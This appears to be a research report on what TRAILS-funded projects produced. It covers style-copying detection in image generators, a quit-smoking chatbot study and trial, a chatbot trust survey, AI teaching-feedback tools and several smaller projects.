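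Those reasons could be challenged in court. The researchers showed each of 1,000 labelled images to three people, and at least two of the three rejected the label for 17% of the images. All three gave the same answer for only about half the images. TagMatch also searches a huge number of combinations and accepts any that occurs in three of an artist's works, so some apparently unique signatures could be coincidences.

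### How often generators copied a style

The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney, using the titles of real paintings followed by the artist's name as prompts. On average, DeepMatch recognised the intended style for 20.2% of the 372 artists. For 16 artists, including Van Gogh, Monet, Renoir and the living painter Jacek Yerka, it attributed more than three quarters of the images to the right person. TagMatch was correct for only about 10% of artists.

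The 20% figure describes generators from 2022 and 2023 and is weak evidence about current ones. A search found no study that repeated the test on newer models. *CopyJudge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a separate project, uses AI models that debate whether a generated image is substantially similar to a copyrighted one. It compares images with particular works, so it does not update the estimate for style.

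The average for the older generators fell from 20% to 8% when Moayeri and colleagues asked for ordinary subjects in an artist's style, such as a bottle in a forest. This suggests that DeepMatch may have recognised some artists partly by their subjects. A picture of water lilies points to Monet even if the brushwork is wrong, but copyright does not protect water lilies as a subject. The researchers did not test generators trained further on one artist's work, which might produce much closer imitations.

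The choice of artists also limits the figure's relevance to copyright. Most of the works in the collection are in the public domain, so a new law on style might not help many of these artists. The study provides less evidence about living artists, who have the most to lose, especially those with fewer than 100 works on WikiArt, whom it excluded.

To check whether the generators were doing anything that human artists had not already done, the researchers compared the generated images with works by the real artist whose style was closest to that of the artist being copied. Whenever DeepMatch flagged generated images as a match, they resembled the copied artist's work more closely than the other artist's work did. This makes it harder to dismiss those cases as ordinary artistic influence, at least by DeepMatch's standard.

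Moayeri and colleagues presented the work at a NeurIPS workshop, then published it at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning venue. They credit NSF award 2229885, other NSF awards, military research grants, and money from Meta and Capital One. Both grant holders are authors, and TRAILS lists a funded project on copyright and generative AI that combines law and computer science. The grant very likely paid for part of the work, but probably not all of it, since the first version appeared less than three months after TRAILS announced the grant.

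### How jurors judge similarity

ArtSavant is meant to inform judges and juries, not replace them. Brauneis's second grant, with Reyna and Sarah Edelson of Cornell, funds research on how jurors decide copyright cases. AI companies often defend their use of copyrighted material as fair use, which US law allows without permission. These cases can depend on whether people see two works as substantially similar and whether they think the new use has transformed the original.

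The team planned three sets of experiments with potential jurors, according to TRAILS. The works in some descriptions of copyright cases would share their general idea and feel, while those in others would share surface details. The researchers would also vary how they explained what an AI system does to the material, then measure trust and judgements of similarity and transformation. The design applies Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory to a distinction courts already make.

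The experiments could show whether a technical explanation of AI changes a verdict when the works stay the same. If it does, the outcome of a case might depend on which side's expert describes the technology. A search found no published results from the project.

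## What came of the grants on chatbots, translation, robots and teaching?

Lorien Abroms, a public health researcher at GW, and David Broniatowski won a first-round grant to study whether chatbots can help people stop smoking. In 2025 they and their colleagues published two papers on the subject, one checking the advice chatbots give and the other reporting a small trial with smokers. The people, subject and dates match the grant, so it very likely paid for at least part of the work.

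### What chatbots tell people who want to quit

*Assessing the Adherence of ChatGPT Chatbots to Public Health Guidelines* (Abroms, Yousefi and colleagues, 2025) compared three chatbots built on ChatGPT. One was Sarah, a World Health Organization chatbot that gives health advice. The researchers built the other two, BeFreeGPT and BasicGPT. They instructed BeFreeGPT to act as a counsellor and gave it two official guides to quitting smoking. BasicGPT was ordinary ChatGPT with shorter answers.

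The team took 12 common questions from Google's search suggestions in February 2024. Some were about established methods, such as nicotine gum, and others about hypnosis, gummies or wearing a necklace. Each chatbot answered each question once. Two people checked up to 150 words of every answer against nine items, and a third settled any disagreements.

Six of the items were about the advice. An answer scored a point for each of these:

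- a way to handle cravings;
- professional counselling;
- support from friends and family;
- nicotine replacement, such as patches or gum;
- other approved medicines;
- no misinformation, which meant not recommending any method outside the guidelines of the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of medical experts.

For questions about pregnancy, the researchers reversed the two items on medication. The last three items, on communication, were whether the answer was clear, showed empathy and encouraged the user to continue. The table's separate scores for advice and communication are calculated from the published results for each item.

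| Chatbot | All nine items | Six advice items | Three communication items | Answers with misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 72% | 60% | 97% | 1 of 12 |
| BeFreeGPT | 50% | 47% | 58% | 4 of 12 |
| BasicGPT | 48% | 56% | 33% | 3 of 12 |

Abroms and colleagues suggest that Sarah did best because it had more detailed instructions, but most of its lead came from its scores for manner. Its advice scored only slightly higher than BasicGPT's, and BeFreeGPT's advice scored lowest even though it had the guidelines. Sarah also ran on a different model, with a setting that made its answers less random, so the comparison can't show how much the instructions mattered.

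The misinformation was mostly about unproven methods. All three chatbots recommended gummies. BeFreeGPT and BasicGPT also endorsed hypnosis and necklaces, and BeFreeGPT suggested switching to a vape and gradually reducing the nicotine. Across the chatbots, answers about medication met 70% of the items, compared with 37% for hypnosis. The paper's text lists quitting "cold turkey" among the questions answered worst, but its table gives that question 59%, the same as nicotine gum.

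An answer could score low for leaving things out, even if everything in it was correct. One about avoiding weight gain, for example, lost a point if it didn't mention friends and family. The omissions are still a concern because some involve effective treatments. Only 14% of answers met the standard on medicines other than nicotine replacement, and 53% met it on nicotine replacement.

The researchers also tried five known tricks for getting ChatGPT to produce harmful or offensive answers. None worked on any of the chatbots.

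### A trial with 23 smokers

The team then revised BeFreeGPT and renamed it BeFreeBot. They added a list of approved stop-smoking products and told the chatbot to ask more follow-up questions and show more empathy. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025) offered it to smokers and reported the results in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*.

They recruited 23 people in early 2025 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Participants had to set a quit date within the next week. For 30 days, a programme called BeFree sent them one or two automatic texts a day with advice on subjects such as cravings and medication. They could also text BeFreeBot at any time, but had to use a different phone number.

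Sixteen people (70%) texted the chatbot at least once, which was the study's main measure of success. Participants sent an average of 14.5 texts each, but seven sent none and four sent between 30 and 96. Conversations took place on about four days on average, and half of the users texted the chatbot only in the first two weeks.

In the survey after four weeks, 13 of 18 respondents were highly satisfied with BeFreeBot, 12 of 17 trusted its answers and 11 of 19 found it helpful. Only 7 of 19 preferred an AI counsellor to a human one. The most common suggestions were to let people reply directly to the BeFree texts and to make the conversations deeper, with less small talk.

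The researchers checked all 328 of BeFreeBot's replies and found none that contradicted the guidelines. Four were off the topic of quitting, 19 were too long, and ten had technical errors, such as a reply that read only "error". The chatbot also did not introduce itself as an AI counsellor to nine of its 16 users, although the team had instructed it to.

This looks like a large improvement on BeFreeGPT, which gave misinformation in a third of its answers, but the two studies are hard to compare. The earlier study deliberately included questions about unproven methods, whereas the smokers in the newer one asked whatever they liked. The newer chatbot also used a later model. Some of the people who checked its replies had helped develop it, which the researchers acknowledge could have introduced bias.

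### Why the trial can't show that the chatbot works

Seven of the 23 participants said at the end that they had not smoked for a week. This 30% rate counts the four who did not answer the final survey as still smoking. Seventeen of the 19 who answered had tried to quit for at least a day, and participants smoked an average of 4.5 fewer cigarettes a day than before.

Nobody knows how many would have quit without BeFreeBot, because the trial had no control group. Every participant had agreed to set a quit date, which may itself have prompted some to stop. Everyone also received the BeFree texts, which the researchers modelled on earlier programmes. They cite a review that found such programmes double the rate of quitting, so the texts alone might explain the result. Comparing people who used the chatbot with those who didn't would not isolate its effect, because the most determined people may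 have been the most likely to use it.

A better test would randomly assign smokers to receive BeFree with or without BeFreeBot. A higher quit rate in the chatbot group would be much stronger evidence that the chatbot helped. The trial would need many more than 23 people, because by a standard calculation, seven people quitting out of 23 is compatible with a true quit rate anywhere from about 16% to 51%. It would also need to last longer than four weeks, since many people who stop smoking start again.

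Earlier trials give some reason to expect a benefit. Abroms and colleagues cite a review of six trials in which older chatbots, with scripted replies, were associated with 66% higher odds of quitting. But those trials were of mixed quality and did not test LLM-based chatbots. The new pilot trial shows that some smokers will use an LLM-based chatbot and like it.

### Bias, trust and chatbots

Adam Aviv of GW and Michelle Mazurek of UMD planned to study how people understand warnings that an AI system may be biased, whether they recognise bias in its answers, and what they do about it. The best-documented result is a survey of how users judge chatbots in general, *Safety Perceptions of Generative AI Conversational Agents* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The paper acknowledges partial support from TRAILS and award 2229885. Both grant holders are authors, so the link to the grant is strong,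 but the survey did not test any warnings.

In December 2024 the team surveyed 123 people in the US, almost all of whom had used chatbots. Respondents rated statements about trust, fairness and risk from 1 to 5. The team adapted the trust statements from an existing scale and the fairness statements from one from workplace research. The researchers wrote their own statements about risk because they knew of no suitable scale.

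The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds questions that people tend to answer in similar ways, and found that participants distinguished between several kinds of risk. Participants thought offensive language was the least likely (an average of 1.7), followed by discrimination (2.2) and unhelpful or false answers (2.9). Their average trust ratings were close to the middle of the scale. Their fairness ratings were higher, especially for politeness (3.9).

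A second method, latent class analysis, sorted participants into three groups with similar patterns of answers:

| | Hesitant Skeptics | Cautious Trusters | Confident Adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 37 | 42 | 44 |
| Used chatbots more than once a week | 41% | 62% | 75% |
| Risk of discrimination | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Risk of unhelpful or false answers | 3.8 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Trust in reliability | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
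| Fairness of decisions | 2.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The Cautious Trusters saw more risk than the Confident Adopters did but trusted chatbots just as much. Telling people about a risk might therefore do little to change their trust, though only an experiment with real warnings could establish that.

Frequent users were more likely to be Confident Adopters, but the survey can't show why. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may use them more. Among non-heterosexual participants, 35% were Hesitant Skeptics, compared with about 16% of the others. Tolsdorf and colleagues advise caution about such differences because the sample was small. The number of groups was also partly a matter of judgement. Some of their statistics supported five groups, but they chose three because three were more useful and easier to interpret.

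The survey was also limited to risks people can see in a chatbot's answers. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 people scenarios based on real incidents. Many participants knew that AI can make things up, but fewer knew about problems in how companies build and release it, such as poor data collection. People who know only the visible problems could underestimate the risk of bias, which often starts with the data.

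### From the survey to an auditing tool

The survey was part of a longer line of research. In *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found a shortage of validated scales for measuring how people see AI. Researchers often adapted old questions or wrote new ones, which makes their results hard to compare.

Another study by the team is closer to what Aviv and Mazurek first proposed. In *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness*, Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked 254 people in the US to investigate whether a chatbot gave problematic, questionable or unfair answers. The study therefore drew on people's direct experience of looking for faults rather than their general opinions.

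The 2025 grant to Aviv, Mazurek and Jan Tolsdorf of GW builds on this work. The team is developing an open-source auditing framework that people and organisations could use to test how an LLM behaves for a particular kind of user or in a particular setting. For example, a hospital might check whether a chatbot gives equally good answers to patients who write in different dialects. According to Maryland Today, the framework is meant to give more people access to evaluation tools the researchers developed with earlier TRAILS support. The article did not name the tools, but they probably include the survey scales and the methods from the probing study. A search found no released version of the framework.

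### Feedback for teachers, and a $4.5 million grant

TRAILS's main example of follow-on funding is a seed project that had adapted AI tools for teaching, which Broniatowski cited in July 2025. Maryland Today reported that the project "led to a series of additional grants", ending with $4.5 million from the Gates Foundation and the Walton Family Foundation. The article placed the project in the first round of seed grants, but TRAILS announced it in the second, in September 2024.

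Four researchers from Morgan State worked with Jing Liu and Wei Ai of UMD on the seed project, which aimed to reduce differences in education by race and ZIP code. Existing research on good teaching concentrates on reading and maths, so the team planned to adapt AI tools designed for maths teachers for use in vocal music, visual arts and physical education.

They probably had in mind M-Powering Teaching, a tool Liu helped develop. According to Maryland Today, it analyses how maths teachers talk with their students and gives the teachers almost immediate feedback. Liu has found that automated feedback works better when teachers also have a human coach, according to TRAILS.

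Adapting this approach to other subjects could be difficult because a transcript can record a student explaining a fraction but leaves out most of what happens when students sing, paint or play basketball. A search found no paper or tool from the adaptation.

The $4.5 million grant funds a maths project led by Liu. The team is creating a large collection of classroom data from 300 teachers of fourth to eighth grade, which researchers and companies could use to study teaching or train AI models. The collection will link recordings and transcripts to lesson materials, surveys and test scores. Educators will also mark examples of good teaching in the transcripts, and the team will use these examples in its own feedback tool, according to Tucker (2025), in *AI Goes to School for Math-Instruction Study*.

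The team's own account gives TRAILS a smaller part in winning this money than Broniatowski did. Maryland Today's *AI Analysis of Classroom Teaching Aims to Boost Math Learning* lists three earlier grants to Liu and Ai:

- a Grand Challenges grant from UMD in 2023, for measuring and improving equity in maths classes;
- $1.5 million from NSF in 2024, for work on lesson planning;
- the TRAILS seed grant, at around the same time as the NSF money.

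Tucker credits the Grand Challenges grant with the project's initial support and does not mention TRAILS. A search found no account from either foundation.

The dates also make it unlikely that the seed grant started the series. UMD announced the $4.5 million on 3 March 2025, less than six months after TRAILS announced the seed grant, and the team must have applied even earlier. Liu and Ai had already done research on maths teaching by then. The seed grant may have strengthened their application, but the new project follows much more directly from their work on maths than from the work on music, art and physical education. Maryland Today named none of the four Morgan State researchers among the project leaders.

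*A Framework for Building High-Quality Education Data* (Liu, Krall and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 experts about how to design the larger project's data collection. Earlier collections often lacked transcripts or clear recordings of students' voices, and privacy rules made them hard to share. The team therefore plans to use better microphones and remove information that could identify anyone. One data scientist warned that 300 teachers is "remarkably small" for some machine learning methods. Other experts said the data should be used to help teachers improve, not to judge them.

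The paper also acknowledges funding from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, Gates and Walton. In January 2026 the team presented the collection at Stanford as data from 300 teachers, according to *Who Speaks and How Does That Matter?* (2026), a notice from EDSI, Liu's research centre at UMD.

### Robots, translation and a research database

The other four projects are from the first round, and there is much less to report about them. Two involve "embodied AI", meaning AI in a physical device such as a robot.

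Huaishu Peng and Ge Gao of UMD and Malte Jung of Cornell are working on communication between blind and sighted colleagues. People build trust partly through nonverbal cues, such as a nod or a glance, which a blind colleague may miss. TRAILS says the team is developing a device that conveys these cues through touch and sound. The team also planned to ask both groups what they value in teamwork. A sighted person might not want a device to report every glance, and a blind person might find constant signals distracting. A search found no test of the device with users.

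Chung Hyuk Park and Zoe Szajnfarber of GW and Hernisa Kacorri of UMD planned to develop a robot companion animal for families of autistic children, many of whom struggle to get professional support. The robot would recognise a child's emotions and behaviour and learn how to respond. Families and others would help design it, and the team would examine whether it could earn trust and work within a group of caregivers, according to TRAILS's project summary. A search found no results from this project either. A useful trial would have to measure whether the robot helps the child and family, because a child could trust it without benefiting.

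Marine Carpuat and Gao, both of UMD, proposed to study how people decide whether a machine translation is correct. This is hardest for those who can't read the original, since a fluent translation can still be wrong. When UMIACS announced the first round, it said the team would compare people with different language skills and experience of the technology, and develop ways to teach them to judge translations better. In September 2024 TRAILS said its members had worked with an immersive language museum to explore how people use translation software and how well it works. The museum work fits the subject of the grant, but TRAILS did not connect the two or give any findings, and a search found no result that could be traced to the grant.

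Susan Ariel Aaronson and Broniatowski planned a searchable website to help policymakers use research on trustworthy AI. According to UMIACS, they would select TRAILS researchers' papers with policy implications, summarise them, and sort them by subject and possible use. They would then test whether policymakers found the site useful. A search found neither the website nor a test of it. TRAILS has a Zotero library that lists its researchers' papers, but without the proposed summaries.
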